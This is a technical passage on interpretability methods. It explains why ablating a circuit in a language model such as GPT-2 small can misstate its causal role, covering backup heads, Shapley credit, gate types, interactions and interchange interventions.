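When a component's direct and total effects disagree, freezing parts of the model shows where the compensation comes from. The experimenter ablates the component three times: with everything after it frozen at its intact values, with only the normalisation scale free to change, and with everything free. If the logit falls by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, normalisation has restored 0.1 and the later components another 0.2. That 0.2 is a net figure, because some later components may have lowered the logit while others raised it. Freezing also removes any genuine influence the component has through later ones, so the frozen result can't replace the total effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the scale most.

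Backups show up only when the experimenter ablates components in groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. A shortcut is to ablate the heads already found and then test the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored 141 heads by how much their effects grew once the three name movers were gone. These scores ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for scores from ablating heads one at a time in the intact model. The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers.

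When causes act at the same time, there may be no known head to start from. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components, and adding activations as well as removing them. Chen and colleagues used both adding and removing to find OR gates.

Researchers can also remove a whole circuit and look for a backup. Punzo and colleagues deleted the edges of their circuits for living agents and inanimate causes, then ran the search again on what was left of each model. In all four models, the new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. They note that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many edges, or one that shows up only with other data or another search objective. Deleting the circuit also cuts the direct connection from the input to the first MLP layer, so a backup that depends on that layer to read the verb would fail too, and the search would miss it.

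## From a large effect to the main cause

Backups can make an important circuit look minor. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a circuit can have a large effect on a behaviour without being its main cause. When researchers call a circuit the main cause, they usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Ablating circuit C removes most of the behaviour.
2. Ablating other components, matched to C in number and layer, removes little of it.
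3. C preserves most of the behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else.
4. C is therefore the main cause of the behaviour.

The conclusion is that C causes most of the behaviour, and that no other part of the model matters as much.

### A drop of 80% is not a share of 80%

If ablating C removes 80% of the behaviour, the rest of the model may still contribute more than 20%, because the effects of separate parts often don't add up to 100%. Suppose a model scores 10 on a task, scores 0 with everything ablated, and uses two routes, A and B.

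| How the routes combine | Score with only one route left | Drop from ablating either route | Sum of the two drops | Shapley value of each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 9 | 10% | 20% | 5 |
| Each adds half | 5 | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 100% | 200% | 5 |

When the model needs both route A and route B to produce a behaviour, ablating either one removes the whole behaviour. Even an effect this large therefore doesn't show that the ablated route is the main cause, since A and B can't both be.

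A defender of the argument could reply that the drops just need a fairer way of dividing the credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, provides one. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied it to neurons and *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) to attention heads. To calculate it, switch the components on one at a time, record how much the score rises as each comes on, and average over all possible orders. For two routes, this gives

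value of A = ½ [F(A) − F(∅)] + ½ [F(A and B) − F(B)]

where F(A) is the score with only A left and F(∅) the score with neither. The values always add up to the full gain in score, which single-ablation drops don't.

However, both routes get 5 in all three cases, because (9 + 1)/2, (5 + 5)/2 and (0 + 10)/2 are all 5. The average divides the credit but doesn't show how the routes combine or which one is active. If either route alone is nearly enough, B might be a backup that does almost nothing while A works, and it would still get 5 because of what it would do without A.

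An experimenter can separate the three cases by ablating A alone, B alone and both together, and reporting every score. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) summarises such results with three numbers for each component. It measures how much the component adds in every context, meaning every combination of the other components under study that the experimenter could leave on.

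- **Unique:** the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant:** the gain when all the others are off, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when all the others are off.

Suppose routes A and B together add 10 to a model's score. A's effect can be split into three parts: what it adds whether or not B is present, what it adds only when B is absent, and what it adds only when B is present. If either route is nearly enough by itself, A adds 9 without B and 1 with it, so the parts are 1, 8 and 0. If each route adds half, A adds 5 either way, and the parts are 5, 0 and 0. If the model needs both routes, A adds nothing without B and 10 with it, so the parts are 0, 0 and 10.

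Scoring pairs of components would also distinguish these cases, but it can fail when three components act together. Suppose the right answer is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Knowing any two of the bits doesn't help in guessing the answer. Aghilar and colleagues prove that some standard pair scores are exactly zero in this case, while others are ¼ or −¼ for pairs that have no effect without the third bit.

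They also mean-ablated all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Switching on one of the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.235 when the other nine heads were ablated, but raised it by 0.783 with the most favourable combination of those nine active. The effect probably varies because a name mover also copies the repeated name unless the S-inhibition heads turn its attention away. The 0.783 is the highest value across 512 combinations of the other heads, so it may be somewhat inflated by chance.

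The results for pairs of heads fit the circuit's known structure. The duplicate-token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, as we would expect if both signal that a name is repeated. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, as we would expect if they carry out successive steps.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

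Chen and colleagues apply the same three-way distinction to the edges that lead into one component. Besides AND gates (every edge is needed) and OR gates (any edge is enough), they define ADDER gates (each edge contributes separately). They label each edge according to whether they find it by ablating, by restoring or both ways.

| Found by ablating | Found by restoring | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
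| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

They checked the labels on the indirect-object task by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing a second edge made little further difference. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Part of this agreement is automatic, because an edge gets the OR label only if the ablation search left it out, so the real test of the labels is the two-edge results.

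ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which gives some support to treating ablation effects as shares. But the proportion of each kind of edge depended on the search method. A greedy search found about equal numbers, while a method that learns which edges to keep found many more ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting can't identify other kinds of gate, such as XOR.

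The wiring also depends on which parts the researcher chooses to describe. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, compiled a program that detects the letter A followed by B. One of the model's internal coordinates records whether the pattern has occurred, and a researcher who includes that coordinate needs only addition to predict the output. A researcher who describes the same computation by the previous letter and the current letter finds an AND gate. Adding the two letters' effects explains only about half of the variance, and including their product explains all of it.

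### Name movers, backups and opponents

Erramilli also measured how the effects of groups of heads combine in GPT-2 small. If Δ(U) is the intact model's logit difference minus the logit difference after ablating the set U, a positive value means that the ablation did harm. The interaction between groups A and B is

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

The effect of ablating both routes together, minus the effects of ablating each one separately, is zero if the effects add. In the two-route model, this difference is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 if either route alone is nearly enough, and 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 if the model needs both.

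On the original sentence template, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 obtained by adding the separate effects. If the intact model's logit difference were 1.5 in favour of the right name, the added effects would predict that the right name still led by 0.687 after both ablations, but the wrong name would lead by 0.369. Shapley's rule assigns 0.99 of the joint drop to the name movers and 0.88 to the backups. The backups therefore get almost half the credit, mostly for an effect they have only when the name movers are missing.

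The interaction with the negative name movers was even larger. These figures are averages over 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, with the names in either order. The drop of −0.115 is derived from the other figures, not reported directly.

| Heads ablated | Drop, means written in | Drop, zeros written in |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.304 | −0.115 |
| Negative name movers | −2.270 | −2.335 |
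| Both groups | −0.136 | −0.769 |
| Both groups, if the effects added | −1.966 | −2.450 |
| Interaction | 1.830 | 1.681 |

Under mean ablation, removing the name movers, the heads that copy the right name, lowers the score by 0.304 if the negative heads are intact and by 2.134 if they have been ablated too, about seven times as much. Under zero ablation, removing the name movers alone slightly improves the score, so an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that they do nothing useful. The likely reason that removing them alone does so little damage is that it also removes most of what the negative heads suppress.

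This interaction was larger than the one between name movers and backups in all eight combinations of frame and name order, with both mean and zero replacement. After accounting for all the pairwise interactions, a three-way effect of 0.319 remained with means and 0.601 with zeros.

Erramilli then tested whether the interactions help to predict the results of new ablations, using 240 combinations of heads on one template. Adding up separate effects for the three groups explained 75% of the variance. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89%, but including the one between name movers and backups raised it only to 77%. Erramilli explains that an interaction can be large when two groups are removed completely but add little to the average prediction if the tested combinations rarely come close to that extreme.

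The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. In the two-route model, the joint effect of ablating both routes is smaller than the sum of the separate effects when the model needs both routes, and larger when the routes are interchangeable. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of groups of three features in a model trained on data from individual cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no gates that need several features at once (AND gates). By the logic of the two-route model, however, the result is evidence against backups like those in GPT-2 small, and it leaves AND gates possible.

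A positive interaction is also ambiguous. In GPT-2 small, both interactions that involve the name movers are positive, though one reflects backup and the other suppression. To tell them apart, researchers also need to measure the effect of ablating each of the other groups alone. Ablating the backup heads lowers the logit difference, whereas ablating the negative heads raises it.

### Could the controls have missed a rival?

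The next step in the argument is that control ablations do little damage. This rules out general damage as the explanation for the large effect. But the circuit is the main cause only if no other part of the model matters as much, and random controls are a poor way to look for one that does.

Suppose a proposed circuit has five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and a rival circuit of five other heads matters just as much. The 139 heads outside the proposed circuit can form about 400 million sets of five, so 1,000 random controls will almost certainly not include the rival.

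The best defence of random controls is that they can reveal a rival circuit without containing all of it. About 17% of random sets include at least one of the rival's heads. If the behaviour needs every one of those heads (AND wiring), about 170 of the 1,000 controls will show a large drop, and the researchers will notice. The defence fails if the rival's heads can replace one another, because losing one of them then changes almost nothing.

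Ablation can also miss a rival component that is dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, no score calculated from these measurements can distinguish them, however many controls the researchers run.

Researchers therefore have to search for a rival circuit. They can run their original search again with C's components excluded, ablate the best set of the same size, and compare its effect with C's on held-out prompts. They should then repeat the search with C ablated, to find components that matter only in its absence. If ablating the strongest rival removes 20% of the behaviour and ablating C removes 80%, the comparison supports the claim that C is the main cause.

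Heads that become important after C is ablated might just be reacting to a damaged model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* controls for this by taking 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, the change they made to the output and their depth in the model. Ablating these sets didn't reveal the backup name movers. The resulting rankings scored 0.40 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.94 after ablating the name movers. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads, beyond any general response to damage.

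### What it adds that the circuit works alone

The third step is that C preserves the behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. Joshi and colleagues object that an experiment may find a circuit that produces the behaviour without ruling out others that could produce it equally well.

The reply is that the experimenter has to combine this step with the first one. If a separate circuit outside C could produce the behaviour by itself, the behaviour should have continued when the experimenter ablated C. This holds only if no remaining component interferes with that circuit, as the negative name movers might.

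We can make this more exact by treating C and its complement as the two routes in the Shapley formula:

value of C = ½ [F(C) − F(∅)] + ½ [F(M) − F(M∖C)]

The first bracket is the sufficiency result and the second is the necessity result. Suppose the intact model scores 10, C alone scores 9, the complement alone scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. C's share of the effect is then 9 and the complement's is 1. These scores fit neither of the misleading arrangements, because the complement would have scored well alone if it could replace C, and C would have scored badly alone if it depended heavily on the complement. Passing both tests is therefore much better evidence of dominance than passing only one.

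The calculation is valid only if both tests use the same replacement values and every part of the model belongs to either C or its complement. If experimenters leave the MLP layers running in both tests, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their circuit alone, the result compares the attention heads in C only with the other heads, not with the MLP layers.

Both tests can also miss a rival that overlaps with C. If two interchangeable routes end in the same head, each route together with that head would look dominant, though they share only the head. The completeness test can detect this because it also ablates parts of C.

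### Supplying, enabling and computing

A circuit that passes every test so far may still not drive the behaviour in the usual sense. It may supply information that other components use, or keep the model in a state in which they can work. In either case, ablating it can have the same effect as ablating a component that computes the answer.

In an invented example, a model adds single digits. One component puts the model into a state for arithmetic, another represents the first number, and a third represents the sum. While the model works on "2 + 5 =", the experimenter replaces one component's activation with zeros or with its value from another addition.

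| Component | Zeros | From "3 + 4 =" | From "6 + 2 =" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the model into an arithmetic state | Wrong answer | 7 | 7 |
| Carries the first number | Wrong answer | 8 | 11 |
| Carries the sum | Wrong answer | 7 | 8 |

Swapping in activations from another prompt distinguishes the three components, which all look equally necessary when zeroed. The enabling component has the same activation on every addition, so swapping it changes nothing. Swapping the component that carries the first number makes the model compute "3 + 5" or "6 + 5" instead of "2 + 5", depending on the other prompt. Swapping the component that carries the sum makes the model give the other prompt's answer, which changes the output only if the two sums differ.

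Li and Subramani examined three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One was an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to the start of the text whatever the text contains, so it could well be an enabling component. Another sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences, so it seems to collect the information that each task needs. A component that many tasks share may therefore still handle content specific to each of them, but attention patterns alone don't show what it does with that content.

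Some large effects come from the ablation itself. In one of Erramilli's compiled programs, two coordinates record whether the pattern "A followed by B" is true or false, and one of them is always on when the program runs normally. With both set to zero, the output predicted the right answer less well than a constant guess would. Losing the information could explain a fall to the level of guessing, but the rest of the damage came from a combination of values that the program never produces.

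Researchers also make mistakes when they infer a cause from a chain of smaller effects. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have survived without it. Likewise, showing that a component affects the name movers, and that the name movers affect the answer, doesn't prove that the component affects the answer, so the experimenter has to measure that effect too.

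Researchers who keep only the components that change the final answer may not learn how an important component gets its information. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists found a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but no components that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new circuit contained features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Researchers who suspect that a component only passes on a result can use the same method to look for where the model computes it.

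### The average prompt and a particular prompt

The argument usually rests on averages over many prompts, but people often draw conclusions about single cases, such as why a model gave one particular answer. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between the two. An ablation experiment typically shows that

average of F(M∖C) over prompts ≠ average of F(M) over prompts

whereas the claim that C was necessary for the answer to prompt x₀ is

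answer to x₀ without C ≠ answer to x₀ with C

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on each of 100 prompts, and ablating C lowers the average to 1. The logit difference might have fallen to 1 on every prompt, or it might have fallen to 0 on 75 prompts and stayed at 4 on the other 25. An average drop of zero can even hide a strong effect, if the ablation raises the logit difference on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest.

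An experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and observe both outcomes, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about individual cases largely unverifiable without further assumptions, which therefore seems too pessimistic for neural networks. But the two runs don't settle what "without C" means, which may depend on the replacement value and on whether later components are free to respond. Joshi and colleagues similarly write that a necessity claim requires a model of what is held fixed.

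Researchers can report how the drop is distributed over prompts and the share of prompts on which the answer changes. A result for one prompt may not apply to others, so a claim about a particular prompt should be based on the run for that prompt.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A common example was saying that an intervention had found "the" circuit. The estimate depends on how the annotators interpreted words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it measures a risk of misunderstanding more than a rate of false claims.

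### Why ablation tests involvement and not the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues explain this limit with a simple causal model of an ablation experiment. Its variables are the input x, the output Y, and a binary variable Z that indicates whether the experimenter has ablated the component.

Y = M(x) if Z = 0

Y = D(x) if Z = 1

M(x) is the intact model's output and D(x) is the degraded output. Z has only two values, and the causal model has no variable for the information that the component carries. In the addition example, the same causal model, with the same D, fits both the component that carries the first number and the one that carries the sum, so an experiment that only turns Z on and off can't distinguish them.

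A test that keeps only the circuit has the same limit. Z then records whether the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit. The result shows whether the remaining parts can produce the behaviour, but not what each part represents. A proposed algorithm may have inspired the choice of components, but neither test uses that algorithm to predict what happens when a component's information changes.

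Interchange interventions do use the algorithm in this way. If a component carries the sum, moving its activation from "6 + 2 =" to "2 + 5 =" must make the model answer 8, and any other answer counts against the hypothesis. The 100 additions of two single digits form 9,900 ordered pairs of different prompts, and each pair is a separate test of the hypothesis, with a specific answer predicted in advance.

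The prompts still have to distinguish between the candidate algorithms. If every sum in the test is below 10, a component that represents the whole sum will give the same results as one that represents only its last digit. Swapping in an activation from "6 + 7 =" can distinguish them, because the first component should make the model answer 13, while the second should change only the last digit of the answer.
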